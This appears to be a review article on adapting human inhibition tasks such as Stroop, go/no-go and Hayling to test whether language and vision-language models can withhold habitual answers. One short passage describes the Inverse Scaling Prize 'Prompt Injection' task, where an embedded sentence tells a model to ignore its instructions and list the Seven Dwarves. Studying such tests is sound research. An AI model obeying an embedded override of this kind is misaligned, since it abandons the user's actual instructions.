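# Adapting Human Inhibition Tasks to Test Whether Language Models Can Withhold Prepotent Responses

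## What human inhibition tasks ask for, and how a language model responds

In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as RED printed in blue ink and has to name the ink color. The correct answer is "blue", but a fluent reader thinks of "red" at once and has to hold that answer back. Psychologists call "red" the prepotent response, meaning the response that a stimulus or habit would produce if no instruction opposed it. Inhibition means holding back a prepotent response because an instruction or goal requires it. The term describes behavior and does not specify what happens inside the person.

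Three other standard tests of inhibition are the flanker, go/no-go and stop-signal tasks. Researchers now adapt such tests for language models, the programs that generate text in chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A model can receive the Stroop trial as an image, or as a sentence stating that the word RED appears in blue. Both versions test whether an instruction can override the answer that the input most strongly cues.

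### The four tasks

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, timed 100 students as they named colors from printed sheets. They took 63.3 seconds on average to name 100 colored squares, and 110.3 seconds, or 74 percent longer, to name the ink of 100 words that spelled other colors. When 70 other students read color words aloud, conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, too little to count as a reliable difference. Modern versions present one word at a time on a screen. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave people four keys for four colors and mixed three types of trial. On congruent trials the word agrees with the ink (RED in red), on incongruent trials it conflicts (RED in blue), and on neutral trials it is unrelated to color (SHIP in blue). The usual measure is interference, the extra time or extra errors on incongruent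 trials compared with congruent ones. Stroop compared against colored squares, a neutral baseline, and interference figures are comparable only if they share a baseline. An intrusion error is a wrong answer that exactly matches the printed word.

Stroop attributed the effect to practice, since people read words far more often than they name colors. Later work supports this. MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect* (2015), describes an experiment in which he and Dunbar trained people over several days to call unfamiliar white shapes by color names. As the training went on, the shapes began to interfere with color naming when they were printed in color. An experimenter can therefore train a new prepotent response as well as use one that people already have.

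In the flanker task, the conflict comes from neighboring objects. A person sees a column of arrows and presses the left or right key to match the middle one. On an incongruent trial, the middle arrow might point left while the arrows above and below it point right. Hedge and colleagues used plain lines as neighbors on neutral trials. Interference is again measured in response time or errors. MacLeod notes that in an older version with letters, neighbors interfere more if they sometimes appear as targets themselves, which suggests that part of the interference comes from the response associated with them.

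In the go/no-go task, the correct response on some trials is to do nothing. In the version that Hedge and colleagues ran, letters appeared one by one, and people pressed the space bar for three of the four letters in a block and withheld the press for the fourth. With the letters B, K, T and W, for instance, W might be the no-go letter. Pressing became the habit because three quarters of the trials required it. The usual measure is the rate of false alarms, also called commission errors, which are presses on no-go trials. Researchers also count missed go trials, because someone who never presses makes no false alarms.

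In the stop-signal task, the signal to hold back comes after the cue to respond. Hedge and colleagues showed people a square or a circle and had them press the matching key as fast as they could. On a quarter of the trials, a tone sounded shortly after the shape appeared, telling them to cancel the press. The gap between shape and tone, called the stop-signal delay, started at 250 milliseconds. It grew by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shrank by 50 after each failure, so that people failed about half the time. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers have to estimate how long stopping takes, which is called the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT). As Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019) explain in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, they do this by modelling going and stopping as two processes that race each other. The estimate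 is unreliable if people wait to see whether the signal will come, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend using stop signals on only a quarter of trials and explicitly telling people not to wait.

### Interference, restraint and cancellation

In a Stroop or flanker trial, two answers compete, and the person always has to respond with the right one. *Large-scale functional neural network correlates of response inhibition* (Zhang, Geng and Lee, 2017) calls this demand interference resolution. The go/no-go task requires restraint. The no-go letter is on the screen from the start, so the person has to avoid starting a response. The stop-signal task requires cancellation, which means stopping a response that may already be under way.

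Sebastian, Pohl and colleagues (2013), in *Disentangling common and specific neural subprocesses of response inhibition*, combined all of these demands in one display. A white arrow appeared inside an ellipse, and participants pressed the key matching its direction. To create interference, the experimenters put a right-pointing arrow on the left side of the ellipse. To demand restraint, they turned the ellipse blue at the moment the arrow appeared. To demand cancellation, they turned it blue after a short delay, initially 220 milliseconds. The remaining 62.5 percent of trials had no conflict and no blue ellipse, which kept the tendency to respond strong.

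In this display, restraint and cancellation differ only in when the ellipse changes color, so Littman and Takács, in *Do all inhibitions act alike?* (2017), treat a no-go trial as a stop trial with zero delay. Psychologists disagree about whether a single ability meets all these demands. Algom and Chajut, in *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* (2019), argue that the Stroop effect reflects selective attention and is not evidence of top-down control.

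### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for each further token.

A setting called temperature governs the pick. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the temperature T as a divisor:

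p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely to be chosen, and by convention a temperature of zero means always choosing it. Suppose that on the RED-in-blue trial a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "red" 0.4 at temperature 1. The software will then produce "red" on about four runs in ten, compared with about three in ten at temperature 0.5 and none at zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero therefore raises accuracy on this trial from 60 to 100 percent without any change to the model.

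*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models, all at temperature zero and with one response per step. Its accuracy scores therefore reflect only the answer each model found most probable and don't measure how close the second most probable answer was.

A researcher who can see the probabilities can measure that closeness directly. The log-probability margin is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the prepotent answer's probability. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used it in a test where a made-up glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and the model has to complete a sentence about a word related to "doctor". The correct completion is "forest" and the habitual one is "hospital". For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, the margin was about 8.0, which makes "forest" about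 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". When Wang replaced "doctor" with the bland word "class" and changed nothing else, the margin rose to about 16.8, a ratio of about 19 million. A score based only on which of the two words is more probable would be perfect in both cases, while the margin shows that the familiar meaning of "doctor" still affected the result.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Given "Name the ink color", it may write more exam questions. Instruction training then uses examples of requests and good replies to make a model likely to follow instructions, but it does not remove the tendency to give habitual responses. Wang found interference on average in all 11 models tested, both base and instruction-trained, though it was smaller in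 the instruction-trained models after accounting for other differences. None of these models was large by current standards.

Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before the answer. A model in this mode can spell out the rule, note that the word is a distraction and work out the color before answering. Hou and colleagues allowed their three reasoning models up to 8,192 tokens of output, while the other 51 answered directly. The mode also changes the meaning of a log-probability margin. If the reasoning text already contains "so the answer is blue", the probability of "blue" at the answer position will be close to 1 however hard the trial was.

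In the stop-signal task, a person sees the shape, starts to move and only then hears the tone. A chat model reads its whole input before it writes the first token of its answer, so if a researcher types the shape and the tone into one message, the model has both before it starts to respond. In Littman and Takács's terms, the delay is zero, and the trial is a go/no-go trial rather than a stop-signal trial. A test of cancellation needs a signal that reaches the model after it has begun its answer.

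### What carries over from the human tasks

Hou and colleagues included the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks in their set and listed the changes they had to make. They replaced the ink with written color labels, the flanker keys with the words LEFT and RIGHT, and pressing or not pressing with the words PRESS and WITHHOLD. They also removed the deadlines and reaction times from all three tasks. Their set has no stop-signal task. The table compares what the human tasks rely on with what a model that receives one typed message can provide.

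| What the human task relies on | Its role for people | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Makes the habitual response hard to hold back | None. A researcher can limit the number of tokens, but the model is not in a hurry |
| Motor response | A key press or spoken word, which takes time to prepare and carry out | None. The model writes a token, and "no response" usually has to be a written word as well |
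| Practice | Years of reading (Stroop), or a long run of go trials (go/no-go) | Partial. Patterns in the training text, and earlier trials left visible in the input |
| Reaction time | The main measure of interference, and the basis for estimating SSRT | None on the same scale. Errors, log-probability margins and the length of reasoning text are substitutes |
| A signal that arrives late | Turns restraint into cancellation (stop-signal) | None in a single message |

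The loss of reaction time is probably most serious for the Stroop and flanker tasks, because conflict largely affects people's speed. In the human records that Hou and colleagues used for comparison, Stroop accuracy was 97.6 percent on congruent trials and still 92.5 percent on incongruent ones. A text version therefore has to use errors or probabilities to detect an effect that in people is mostly a delay. No people took the text versions, so, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, a gap between their human and model scores combines the difference between people and models with the difference between two forms of a test.

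Practice is the ingredient of human inhibition tasks that transfers best to language models. However, while a person carries the habit of pressing from one go trial to the next, a model normally keeps nothing between separate conversations, so it can build up a habit over trials only if the earlier trials are still in the input. Sending each go/no-go trial in a new conversation removes the run of go trials that was supposed to make the response prepotent.

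### Why the measurement is wanted

A model can have a rule in its input and still give the habitual answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example based on a well-known puzzle about breeding rabbits, which leads to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The paper changes the puzzle so that the first pair is permanently infertile, which means that the number of rabbits never grows. A model without a reasoning mode got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and used the Fibonacci sequence anyway. This is one hand-picked case, but *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports the same tendency more broadly. It tests eight categories of instruction that run against the conventions models learn in training, and leading models of the time often followed the trained pattern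 instead.

However, models can break a known rule for reasons other than failed inhibition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct procedure for a problem and then fails to carry it out. It treats this as a problem of memory during execution, which need not involve a habitual answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows a similar case from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, which was asked to write two poems totalling at least 300 words. Its output broke this rule even though its reasoning text had taken the rule into account. The model may habitually write short poems, or it may just be bad at counting words. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, and the paper uses it only to illustrate the failure, without claiming how common it is. A Stroop-style test can better distinguish these explanations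 because the tester knows the prepotent answer beforehand and can check whether the wrong answers match it.

Models also hold back quite well in some settings. *Don't Say It!* (2026) has models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain obvious related words. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, only 34.0 percent of the descriptions by Google's gemma-3-4b-it avoided them. When the prompt listed the words and banned them, 91.2 percent did. The first figure shows that the model would usually have used the words if left alone, so the second can't be explained just by the words being unlikely to come up.

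## Showing that a response is prepotent

A model that follows the rule "do not say 'hospital'" may have withheld the word, or the word may never have been likely. Both cases produce the same correct answer, so a tester has to run the prompt without the rule and see what the model produces. The Taboo study of gemma-3-4b-it included such a run.

The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), none of the texts named a concept when the prompt told models to avoid it. When the prompt mentioned the concept without banning it, 48.3 percent of the texts named it, which makes the ban appear highly effective. But when the prompt did not mention the concept, only 10.0 percent named it, so in the other 90 percent of cases the models had no response to withhold until the prompt introduced the concept.

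A rule that bans a word usually names it, and naming a word may make the model more likely to use it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) argues that a model has to represent something internally to follow an instruction not to mention it. A tester who names the forbidden word in the rule therefore needs two baseline prompts, one without the word and one that contains it without banning it. Alternatively, the tester can write the rule without the word. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, indirect rules of this kind also cut explicit mentions to zero, although the meaning of the texts still drifted slightly toward the banned concept.

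A response can become prepotent for a language model because pretraining tied it to the input, the prompt repeated it, or instruction training made it a habit. Each source needs its own baseline.

### Measuring prior strength

The basic measurement takes one extra prompt, which omits the rule but keeps the rest of the wording. The tester records the model's probability on this prompt for the prepotent answer, here called the distractor, and for the answer that the rule would require, called the target.

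prior strength = log P(distractor) − log P(target)

A positive value means the model favors the distractor when no rule opposes it. With natural logarithms, the value is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.72. Suppose a model gives "hospital" a probability of 5 percent and "forest" 0.001 percent after "A word related to doctor is". "Hospital" is then 5,000 times as probable, and the prior strength is about 8.5 nats.

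The same example shows a weakness in the measure. At 5 percent, "hospital" is not what the model would usually say. It is much more probable than "forest" because "forest" is such an odd answer, and the model may well give "nurse" 40 percent. So the tester also needs the distractor's probability on its own. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) calls this quantity semantic pressure, or P0, and defines it as the probability, before any ban, that the answer's first word is the forbidden one. Only the complete word counts, so "Parisian" is not a match for "Paris". The paper then adds the ban, measures the probability again as P1, and takes P0 − P1 as the size of the suppression.

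Violations of the ban became more frequent as P0 rose, as they should if P0 measures prepotency. However, the difference P0 − P1 can't exceed P0, so if the forbidden word starts at 0.1, even perfect suppression scores only 0.1. It therefore makes sense to compare suppression only between items, or between models, with similar starting values.

Token probabilities are not available for some commercial models. In that case, a tester can run the prompt without the rule many times at temperature 1 and count how often the prepotent answer appears. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a response that appears 90 percent of the time from one that appears half the time, but not to distinguish one that appears once in a thousand runs from one that appears once in a million.

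### Associations from pretraining

The test in which Wang redefined "doctor" as "forest" has 176 items of this kind. They cover four families of conflict, and each item has a measure of prior strength. Wang worded each item in four ways: as a rule of a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document, and a definition for one passage only. Eleven open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), produced 7,744 observations.

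The neutral control, with a bland word in place of "doctor", cancels out general differences between the two answers, such as how common each word is. Wang averaged over about six bland words per item and defined interference as

interference = mean neutral margin − conflict margin

For the doctor item in its glossary wording, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had a mean neutral margin of 16.64 and a conflict margin of 8.03, so the interference was 8.61 nats. This means the odds of "forest" over "hospital" were about 5,500 times lower with the familiar word than with a bland one. Accuracy would not show this, because the conflict margin is still positive. The item is an unusually strong example, since the model's average interference was 2.56 nats.

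The models' average interference ranged from 1.31 nats for the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The wording made a large difference. Interference averaged 3.15 nats when the definition was the rule of a game and 1.75 when it came from a technical document, so a test with a single wording could report nearly double the effect of another. The families differed even more:

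| Conflict family | Example: word, new meaning, distractor | Mean interference (nats) | Added interference per nat of prior strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | small, big, tiny | 1.16 | 0.026 (not reliable) |
| Arbitrary new meaning | doctor, forest, hospital | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Second meaning or entity | jaguar, car, animal | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical definition | thread, process, sewing | 2.54 | 0.185 |

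The last column comes from a regression that tests whether items with a stronger prior also show more interference. Wang measured the prior with a prompt such as "a word related to doctor is", with no definition before it. Across all families, each extra nat of prior strength was associated with 0.114 nats more interference (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.15). This estimate adjusts for word frequency, number of tokens, wording, conflict family, model family, model size and instruction training. Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats, so the predicted difference in interference between the weakest and strongest priors is about 2.3 nats, roughly as large as the average effect.

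A tester can therefore use prior strength to choose items, at least in three of the families. The regression doesn't prove that the prior causes the interference, because Wang compared different words and did not strengthen any one word's association, so some other property of the words could be responsible. The antonyms are an awkward exception, since Wang considers them the closest match to the Stroop task. The antonym items ask for "a synonym of" the word, while the other families ask for "a word related to" it. This difference may explain the missing slope, but Wang's data can't show whether it does.

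In a second experiment, Wang used activation patching on five of the smaller models. This method copies some of a model's activations, the numbers it computes for every token at every layer, from one run into another to see how the output changes. Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three places: the word that receives the definition, the new meaning inside the definition, and the word in the question. Patching all three together restored, on average, between 92 and 106 percent of the margin that the models had lost because of the conflict.

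Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from a different item and left the other two activations unchanged. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the original patch had lowered the distractor's raw score by 3.72 nats and barely changed the target's, so the margin improved by 3.89 nats. After the swap, the distractor's score fell by 6.02 nats, but the target's fell by 8.04, leaving the margin about 2 nats worse than with no patch. In the other four models, the distractor's score also fell after the swap, but the margin did not recover.

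Weakening the habitual answer is not enough if the required answer also loses support. Tests of methods for improving inhibition should report the probabilities of the two answers separately, because a drop in the habitual answer alone can look like success. Unlike the regression, the experiment used only antonym items, for which prior strength did not predict interference, so it can't explain why stronger priors go with more interference on other items. The swapped activations also generally came from items with a different required answer. The required answer may therefore have lost support because the patch brought in the wrong word, rather than because it broke the link between a word and its definition.

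### Memorized phrases and sentence completion

Some sentences have an ending that almost everyone supplies. Psychologists use them in the Hayling test. In *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*, Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2024) gave the test to 66 stroke survivors and 70 healthy adults. In the first part, people complete 15 sentences sensibly, for example "The captain stayed with the sinking..." with "ship". In the second part, they hear 15 sentences and have to complete each with an unconnected word, such as "table".

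The Hayling test has two safeguards that model studies often lack. *Executive function abilities in cognitively healthy young and older adults* notes that the test uses high-cloze sentences, which most people complete with the same word. The first part of the test then checks whether the person taking it also gives the expected endings. Moore and colleagues argue that this makes the Hayling test a clearer case of suppression than the Stroop task, in which a person might avoid reading the word by looking at a single letter.

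The scoring is also worth copying. For "The dough was put in the hot...", "oven" is a category A error, which corresponds to an intrusion error. "Bread" and "freezer" are category B errors because they are connected to the sentence or its usual ending. "Train" is correct. Healthy people often find unconnected words by naming objects they can see in the room, so a correct answer may reflect this strategy as much as an effort to suppress "oven".

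Loconte, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, gave an Italian version to four chat models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-3.5 made four category A errors in 15 sentences, a score below the 5th percentile for adults in their thirties. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 made none, but each made five to seven category B errors. Loconte and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's category A errors came mainly from repeating words it had used for earlier sentences, so most of them do not show that it failed to withhold the natural ending. The instructions also included "banana" as a sample answer, and a model could get every sentence right by writing "banana" each time. A tester can close this loophole by forbidding repeats and scoring them separately from sensible endings.

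Norms collected from people don't guarantee that a given model has the same habit. For a model, the first part of the Hayling test should use the same sentences as the second, in separate conversations. The tester can then record the probability of the expected ending and keep only the sentences where that probability is high.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes Memo Trap, a similar test that uses famous phrases. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of Memo Trap's 936 prompts asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The scoring compares the probability of "heavy" with that of "fonder", the proverb's usual ending. Human raters agreed with the intended answer on every prompt in a sample. In most series of models, larger models were less accurate,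 and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

Larger models may do worse because they are worse at following the instruction, or because they know the proverb better, which makes its usual ending harder to override. McKenzie and colleagues favor the idea that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining. Running "Absence makes the heart grow" without the instruction would help separate the two explanations by showing how strongly each model favors "fonder" to begin with. Two models that differ in accuracy only because their priors differ may be equally able to withhold the response.

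Memo Trap also has a loophole. A model could write "fonder" and then continue the sentence until it ends in "heavy", which would satisfy the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest putting a period after each option so that the word ends the sentence.

Later models with a reasoning mode handle such conflicts differently. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Memo Trap to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and varied how much reasoning text each wrote. The two OpenAI models became more accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with its reasoning mode on than off, and its accuracy then stayed level as the reasoning grew longer. On Redefine, a contest task that sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, Claude Sonnet 4 improved with more reasoning, while the OpenAI models hardly changed. Reasoning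 can therefore help a model override one pretrained association but make the same model worse at overriding another.

### Repetition within the prompt

A prompt can also create a habit. Psychologists see a version of this in infants, which they call the A-not-B error. A baby who has found a toy under box A several times will often reach for box A again, even after watching someone hide the toy under box B.

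Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, turned it into a test for language models. They showed a model between 3 and 25 solved two-option multiple-choice questions, with the options arranged so that the answer was always A. The model then had to answer a new question whose correct answer was B. In the comparison condition, the examples did not follow this arrangement. The study tested two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, using 100 questions from each of four datasets.

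The largest drop was in Llama3-8b's accuracy on math questions. After 25 examples, its accuracy was 36 percent in the comparison condition and 6 percent when all the examples had the answer A. The much larger Llama3-70b fell only from 28 to 24 percent on the same task, and the all-A examples had little effect on science questions in any model. Llama3-8b's math accuracy still dropped when it was asked to explain its answers, from 48 percent with no examples to 18 percent after 25 examples with the answer A.

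These accuracies should be compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. Llama3-70b scored well below that in the comparison condition, so something other than the run of A answers was already pushing it toward wrong answers. Qwen1.5-7b's math accuracy rose from 64 to 88 percent after three examples with the answer A, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bias between the letters A and B. When they relabeled the options C and D, the repeated answer lowered accuracy as expected. Testing how the model chose between A and B before it saw any examples could have revealed this bias.

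Whether the A-not-B test measures inhibition is also debatable. The prompts didn't instruct the models to ignore the position of earlier answers, and after twenty-five answers of A, another A is a reasonable guess for a model that can't solve the question. The drops were largest on math, where the models were least accurate, which fits this reading. For comparison, Han and colleagues tested four math students, two in each condition, and found a difference of at most 2 percent between conditions. Four people are too few to establish how resistant adults are, and these students could probably solve the problems without guessing.

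Another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, Pattern Match Suppression, does include an instruction against the pattern. It asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, and supplies the first five, "A, B, A, B, A", so the correct sixth symbol is A. Among the larger models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, only GPT-4 and an instruction-trained series of GPT-3 models ever got it right. The smallest models in most series also gave some correct answers, which McKenzie and colleagues suggest is because they were worse at picking up the alternation. If so, these small models outscored larger ones because they had a weaker tendency to continue the pattern. Running the prompt without the words "but ending unexpectedly" would show whether a model has picked up the pattern.

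Newer models do better on similar tasks. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate on Pattern Match Suppression when it reasoned for longer. They also tested models on Repetitive Algebra, which gives nine solved problems with the answer 39, then a tenth with the answer 35, and then a final question whose correct answer is 39. This tests whether a model copies the most recent answer, whereas in the A-not-B test all the earlier answers are the same. Most of the models were nearly perfect at every length of reasoning. These results suggest that the errors of 2024 are not a fixed property of language models. However, neither task repeats the A-not-B design, so a long run of identical answers could still have an effect.

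To measure the effect of repetition alone, a tester needs material in which pretraining favors no particular answer. One way to choose it is to follow *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), which used sentences that people complete with the target word only 5 to 15 percent of the time and kept that word out of all the other sentences. The Hayling test does the reverse, using sentences that strongly suggest one ending. If the target word becomes more likely after appearing earlier in the prompt, the earlier appearance is probably the cause. A tester can measure the word's log-probability after zero, three, ten and 25 repetitions, and add the rule against it only once the model strongly favors it.

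### The trained habit of answering

Instruction training makes a model reply to whatever it receives and do what the text asks. Results on two tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize suggest that this training can also strengthen the response a model has to hold back. In one, Resisting Correction, the prompt gives examples and asks the model to repeat sentences exactly. The last sentence contains an error, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often, and McKenzie and colleagues found that this trend was stronger in two model series trained to follow instructions. Pretraining already favors the usual spelling, so the baseline has to include a base model. The difference between a base model and its instruction-trained version on the same prompt estimates how much instruction training added to the tendency to correct.

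In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any commands inside them. One of the sentences then tells it to ignore its instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The correct response is to copy that sentence. The lowest probabilities for the correct copy came from large models in the two instruction-trained series. A habit of obeying would produce this result, but the score measures only the probability of the correct copy, not what the models would have written instead. To count intrusion errors, a tester would have to check whether the output begins to list the dwarves.

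When the correct response is to write nothing, the prepotent response is to reply at all. Chat models end their turn with a special token, so a reply is empty when that token comes first. The lower the token's probability in that position without the rule, the stronger the tendency to reply. This probability is likely tiny in most chat models, so a model that fails may never have learned to produce an empty reply under any instruction. The tester should first check that the model can produce one when the prompt simply asks for it.

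Hou and colleagues had the model write WITHHOLD instead of staying silent, and PRESS on go trials. This avoids the difficulty, but it also removes the conflict with the habit of replying, since both words are replies. PRESS then becomes prepotent only if something else favors it, such as a long run of go trials in the same prompt. The tester can check this by comparing the probabilities of PRESS and WITHHOLD after the run, on a new letter that the rule does not mention.

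## Stroop tests with images: naming the color of printed words

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can take the Stroop task in nearly its original form. It receives a picture of the word RED in blue letters and an instruction to name the ink color. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and the language part of the model processes these numbers together with the instruction and writes the answer. The input doesn't state the ink color in words, so the model has to identify it from the picture. A wrong answer may therefore come from poor color recognition or from a failure to withhold the printed word.

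### Building the images

The instruction has to ask clearly for the ink color. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) used images in which the word, its ink and the background all suggested different colors, with the prompt "Describe the color in this image in one word." The ambiguity was deliberate, but a model that answers with the printed word has still followed the instruction, so this is not a test of inhibition.

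Even among clear instructions, the wording can change the result a great deal. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) printed ten color words in ten ink colors each, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, named the ink on 60.0 percent of the incongruent images when a short prompt asked for it. A longer prompt that also told the model to ignore the written word lowered this to 31.1 percent. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word drew the model toward it, though the two prompts differed in other ways too. Across further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 percent, so a tester who tried only one could rank the same model near the bottom or near the top.

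The tester must also choose whether each image shows one word or a list. A list is closer to Stroop's printed sheets of 100 words, but the model also has to keep its place in the list. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses two words per image. The two words never share a color, in meaning or ink, so if the model gives a wrong color for the second word, the tester can see whether it came from that word's meaning, the first word's meaning or the first word's ink.

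A list can be pure, with only incongruent words, or mixed, with some congruent words too. The tester also needs comparison conditions, because a low score on incongruent words can have several causes.

| Condition | Example | What errors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Incongruent words | RED in blue | A failure to withhold the word, or any of the problems below |
| Congruent words | RED in red | The model skips or repeats words, since reading and color naming give the same answer |
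| Neutral words | DESK in blue | Any readable word disturbs color naming |
| Strings of X | XXX in blue | The model can't see the colors or can't keep its place |
| Word reading | RED in blue, correct answer "red" | The model can't read the words, so they may not interfere |

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that children who can't yet read show little Stroop interference. A model that reads poorly could likewise score well without withholding anything. The word-reading condition, which is easy to overlook, helps detect this.

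### Accuracy on long lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested what happens to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the list gets longer. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version in June 2026. Each image contained between 1 and 40 items (Dolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*). There were five conditions: congruent words, incongruent words, a mixture of the two, neutral office words and strings of X. The models had to name the colors in half of the design and read the words in the other half.

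GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colors correctly on incongruent lists of five words, 57 percent on lists of ten and 15 percent on lists of 40, according to the journal's press release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 percent with 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives 20-word scores of 22 percent for GPT-4o and 76 percent for Claude. The published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes accuracy on congruent lists as excellent and word reading as near-perfect even as the lists grew.

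Models did even worse on mixed lists, where accuracy on the mismatched words was near 0 percent, according to the press release. This probably explains why Dolan reports only 1 percent on incongruent trials for GPT-4o with both 20 and 40 words, and 10 percent for Claude with 40. Those figures can't describe the same lists as the 22, 15 and 24 percent above, but they fit the mismatched words in mixed lists. Anyone who quotes the study should therefore say which kind of list a figure comes from.

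One possible reason for the difference is that some words in a mixed list are printed in the color they name, so reading them gives the right answer. The model may see that its earlier answers partly match the printed words and continue that pattern, much as Llama3-8b continued a run of A answers in the A-not-B test.

The scores appear to count single words rather than whole lists. In an example from the press release, Claude received an image of ten mismatched words without instructions, recognized the Stroop task, and got seven colors right, which was reported as 70 percent accuracy. The unit of scoring matters because whole-list accuracy can fall sharply as lists get longer, even if per-word accuracy stays the same. A model that names each color correctly 95 percent of the time would get every word right in about 77 percent of five-word lists (0.95^5) but only 13 percent of 40-word lists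 (0.95^40). List tests should therefore report accuracy per word. Accuracy at each position in the list is even more useful because it shows whether errors are scattered or begin at some point and continue to the end.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements, except when GPT-5 wrote and ran code to solve the task. These models are now more than a year old, so the results don't show how current models would do on the same lists.

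### Single words with two possible answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a much larger group of models. They gave 108 vision-language models a Stroop task and two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with digits. The standard Stroop task had 42 congruent and 42 incongruent images, each showing one color word, and each flanker task had 180 images. The models always chose between two answers. Harder versions of the three tasks brought the total to 2,220 trials.

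In all three standard tasks, accuracy was reliably lower on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. Most models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters were nearly perfect on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent ones, while the largest, with around 100 billion, were nearly perfect on both. A model that scores well below chance must be choosing the wrong option systematically, as it would if it read the word instead of naming the color.

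The harder versions, called "squared" tasks, add a second conflict. Suppose the target is the word RED printed in blue, and the two options below it are BLUE printed in red and RED printed in blue. The model has to choose the option whose meaning matches the target's ink, which is BLUE printed in red. To do this, it has to ignore the target's meaning and then the options' ink. Luo and colleagues varied the two conflicts separately, which gave four conditions for each task.

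On the squared tasks, the smallest models performed at chance in every condition. Large models did well when neither the target nor the options contained a conflict but fell below chance when both did. No model was nearly perfect in both conditions. GPT-4o, for example, handled the standard conflicts but had trouble with the squared ones.

Luo and colleagues compare this pattern with experiments that force people to answer at a set moment. People who must answer almost immediately guess. With slightly more time, they process the stimulus but the conflict misleads them, and with still more time they resolve it. Luo and colleagues treat model size as analogous to this processing time. The comparison is suggestive, but the human curve follows the same people as their time increases, while the model curve combines different models that also differ in training, and nobody varied the processing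 time of any single model.

Models may also score below chance on the squared Stroop task simply because they pick the option that looks identical to the target. That option is wrong in trials like the example above, where it is RED in blue, but correct when neither the target nor the options contain a conflict. A model that always chose it would therefore produce the reported pattern without reading any words. A tester can check for this by using a third color, so that neither option is identical to the target.

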